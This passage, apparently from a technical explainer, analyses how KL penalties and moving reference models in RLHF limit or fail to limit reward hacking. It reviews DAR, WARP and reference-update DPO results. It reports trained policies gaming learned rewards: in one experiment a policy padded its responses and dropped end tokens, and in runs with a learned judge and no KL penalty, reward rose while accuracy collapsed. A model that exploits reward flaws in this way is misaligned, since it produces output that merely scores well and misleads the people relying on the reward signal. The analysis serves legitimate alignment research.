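The forward KL is a poor defence against reward hacking, though. Suppose the anchor gives a nonsense response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 8 points above everything else. With β = 1, its probability rises to 10⁻⁶·e⁸, or about 0.3%, under the reverse KL and to 87.5% under the forward KL. The forward penalty stays small as long as the policy still gives the anchor's usual responses some of the time. If it gives them 12.5% of the time, the penalty is log 8, or about 2.1, while the average reward rises by 7.

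### What the sample-complexity results mean

The reward model is trained on a finite number n of comparisons, so the policy trained on it is worse than the policy trained on the true reward. Aminian and colleagues bound the loss in true reward and, separately, the loss in the whole objective, which includes the KL penalty.

| | Loss in the objective | Loss in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | shrinks as 1/n | shrinks as 1/√n |
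| Forward KL | shrinks as 1/√n | shrinks as 1/√n |

Halving the bound takes twice as many comparisons at a rate of 1/n and four times as many at 1/√n. The forward-KL rate holds for the loss in true reward only if β also shrinks as 1/n.

The constants are too large for the bounds to say much about real training. For the reverse KL, the bound on the loss in the objective is

(C_cov/β)·128·e^(4R)·R²·log(N/δ)/n

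Here rewards lie between 0 and R, N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C_cov is a coverage constant of at least 1. Even with R = 1, β = 0.1, two candidate functions and 95% confidence, the bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 258,000. With R = 5, bringing the bound down to 1 takes more than 10¹³ comparisons.

The rates are the same with several reference models as with one, but the coverage constant can improve. This constant bounds the ratio of a policy's probability for any response to the anchor's. In the two-response example, either model alone gives one of the responses a probability of 0.2, so a policy could raise that probability to 1, a factor of 5. With the anchor at (0.5, 0.5), the largest factor is 2. Combining the models helps here because each one covers the other's rare response. Two SFT models that differ only in their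 random seed probably have similar gaps in coverage, so SALSA would gain less from combining them.

Aminian and colleagues note that SALSA's weight average has no theoretical guarantee of its own. Their theorems apply to the averaged model only as they would to any single reference model. They give its exact optimum and the same rates, but they don't imply that the averaged model has better coverage than the models it combines or works better than two penalties.

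### A moving anchor acts like a smaller β

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out that preference training almost always uses the initial SFT model as the reference, whereas the original PPO used the previous version of the policy. Several methods partly restore the original approach in the KL penalty.

The simplest version trains the policy to its optimum, makes the result the new anchor, and repeats. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalises them, so after k rounds the policy is

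π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(k·r(x,y)/β)

where π₀ is the initial SFT model. This is the ordinary optimum with β/k in place of β. In the two-response example from the first section, four rounds at β = 1 give B 93% of the time, exactly as one round at β = 0.25 does. Resetting the anchor can change how training gets there, but it doesn't lead to a different set of optimal policies unless the reward changes too.

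He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep part of the penalty on the initial model. Their objective has two penalties, with weight α on the KL from π₀ and 1 − α on the KL from the current policy, π_t. By the same derivation as before, the anchor is a weighted geometric mean of the two models, and the exact update is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^α·π_t(y|x)^(1−α)·exp(A(x,y)/β)

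A is the reward minus the current policy's mean reward for the prompt, and that mean cancels. If we repeat the update, the policy approaches π₀·exp(r/(αβ)), the ordinary RLHF optimum with a KL coefficient of αβ. The table shows the equivalent β for a fixed anchor, starting from β = 1.

| α | After 1 update | After 5 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed anchor) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
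| 0.1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0 (current policy only) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

So the anchor can move and still limit drift, as long as α is above zero. But α = 0.1 eventually allows as much drift as dividing β by 10. Real updates don't reach the exact optimum each time, so the policy moves more slowly than in the table.

### Results with the current policy in the anchor

He and colleagues instead explain their method by arguing that ordinary PPO confines the policy to the overlap between a region around π₀ and a region around π_t, which excludes some high-reward policies. But PPO's clipping only limits each update, so it doesn't restrict where the policy ends up.

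They first added the second penalty to PPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the new policies beat ordinary PPO in 58.5% of comparisons without clipping and 60.4% with it, according to Qwen2-72B-Instruct. They then replaced PPO with a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, called DAR. It samples responses from the current policy and trains on each one with weight

(π₀(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^α·exp(A(x,y)/β)

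In the main experiments an AI judge scored the responses during training, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained Qwen2-7B policies with the SFT model. These are the average win rates over three seeds:

| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

DAR did much better on summaries but hardly better than GRPO on harmlessness. Its advantage was smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences. Its length-controlled win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO and 50.5% for GRPO.

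He et al. also report that DAR gets more reward than the other methods at the same KL, but the KL they plot for DAR is its own weighted penalty. With α = 0.1, a policy with a KL of 50 from π₀ and almost none from π_t would be plotted at about 5. The plot therefore doesn't show that DAR gets more reward at the same distance from the SFT model.

DAR's training also differs considerably from the exact update, because it normalises A by its standard deviation over the batch and caps the weights. With β = 0.05 and a cap of 20, the values used in its ablations, a response reaches the cap when its reward is only 0.15 standard deviations above average. DAR then comes close to imitating all above-average responses equally and ignoring the rest, which may be why its results barely depended on β. The cap also weakens the anchor to π₀. At α = 0.1, a response one standard deviation above average keeps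 the maximum weight until the policy is e¹⁷⁰ times as likely as π₀ to produce it. Much of DAR's gain could therefore come from the normalisation and the cap rather than from the anchor.

### Running averages and replaced references

In *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), which He and colleagues group with other methods that change the reference during training, the anchor is a running average of the policy's weights:

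θ_anchor ← (1 − μ)·θ_anchor + μ·θ

If the policy moves steadily in one direction, a running-average anchor follows at a constant distance. With μ = 0.01, it trails by about 99 updates. On its own, the penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it goes.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested moving references with DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. All three methods train on a fixed set of preferences, so the evidence applies to PPO only by analogy. They used a soft update, which applies the running average above at every step, and a hard update, which copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

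DPO pushes less hard on a pair as the policy learns it. The strength of the push is σ(−β·m), where m is the policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses minus the reference's gap. At β = 0.05, a pair with m = 60 gets a push of about 0.05. Copying the policy into the reference resets m to zero and the push to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this helps the policy recover when it has started making both responses in a pair less likely and unfamiliar text more likely. But each reset also renews the push to separate the pair, so nothing in the loss stops the policy from drifting.

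With Llama3-8B, updating the reference policy raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27–28% for DPO and from 14.4% to 28–30% for IPO. KTO's win rate rose from 14.2% to at most 16.5% with the same update settings, and to 20.7% with a soft update at μ = 0.6. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the baseline figures from another paper whose set-up they copied, so small differences in training could account for part of the gains.

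A better test compared quality with KL from the original SFT model. On Anthropic's data, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model performed similarly with fixed and moving references at low KL. As KL rose, quality fell sooner with the fixed reference. Ordinary DPO at β = 0.01 and the moving version at β = 0.03 had about the same KL, which fits the idea that moving the reference weakens the penalty. The moving version's better quality at equal KL must have another cause, such as the path training took. The evidence comes from GPT-4's ratings on 150 prompts.

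The results for different update schedules are harder to explain. Replacing the reference every 64 steps made DPO lose to ordinary DPO, with 29.6% wins and 51.0% losses, and replacing it more often than every 16 steps made training unstable. Yet the soft update with μ = 0.6, which keeps the reference less than one step behind the policy, beat ordinary DPO by 42.4% to 32.4%. The soft update may have run less often than the paper states.

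In the summarisation runs, one pass over the 73,396 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps, so a reference replaced every 512 steps changes only once, about 61 steps before the end. By then the learning rate should be about an eighth of its peak. The 6.9-billion-parameter IPO policy trained this way still beat the ordinary version by 52.5% to 38.2%. Unless the late reset caused unusually large updates, much of that difference probably came from variation between runs.

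### Training without a fixed reference

In the most direct recent test, He and colleagues set α to zero, leaving the current policy as the only anchor. On the helpfulness task, the policy hacked its reward by writing needlessly long responses, and 8% of them lacked the end-of-response token. Reducing α had improved results until it reached zero, so even a small weight on the original SFT model was enough to prevent this failure.

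Removing the reference is easier to justify when the reward comes from an exact check. He and colleagues cite DAPO, a 2025 system for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as evidence that training can work without a reference, and conclude that the need for one depends on the task. If a program checks the final answer, the policy can't gain by drifting towards text that a learned reward model overrates, although it can still exploit gaps in the check. A learned judge doesn't provide this protection. In Rentschler and Roberts's long runs with a learned judge and no KL penalty, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.
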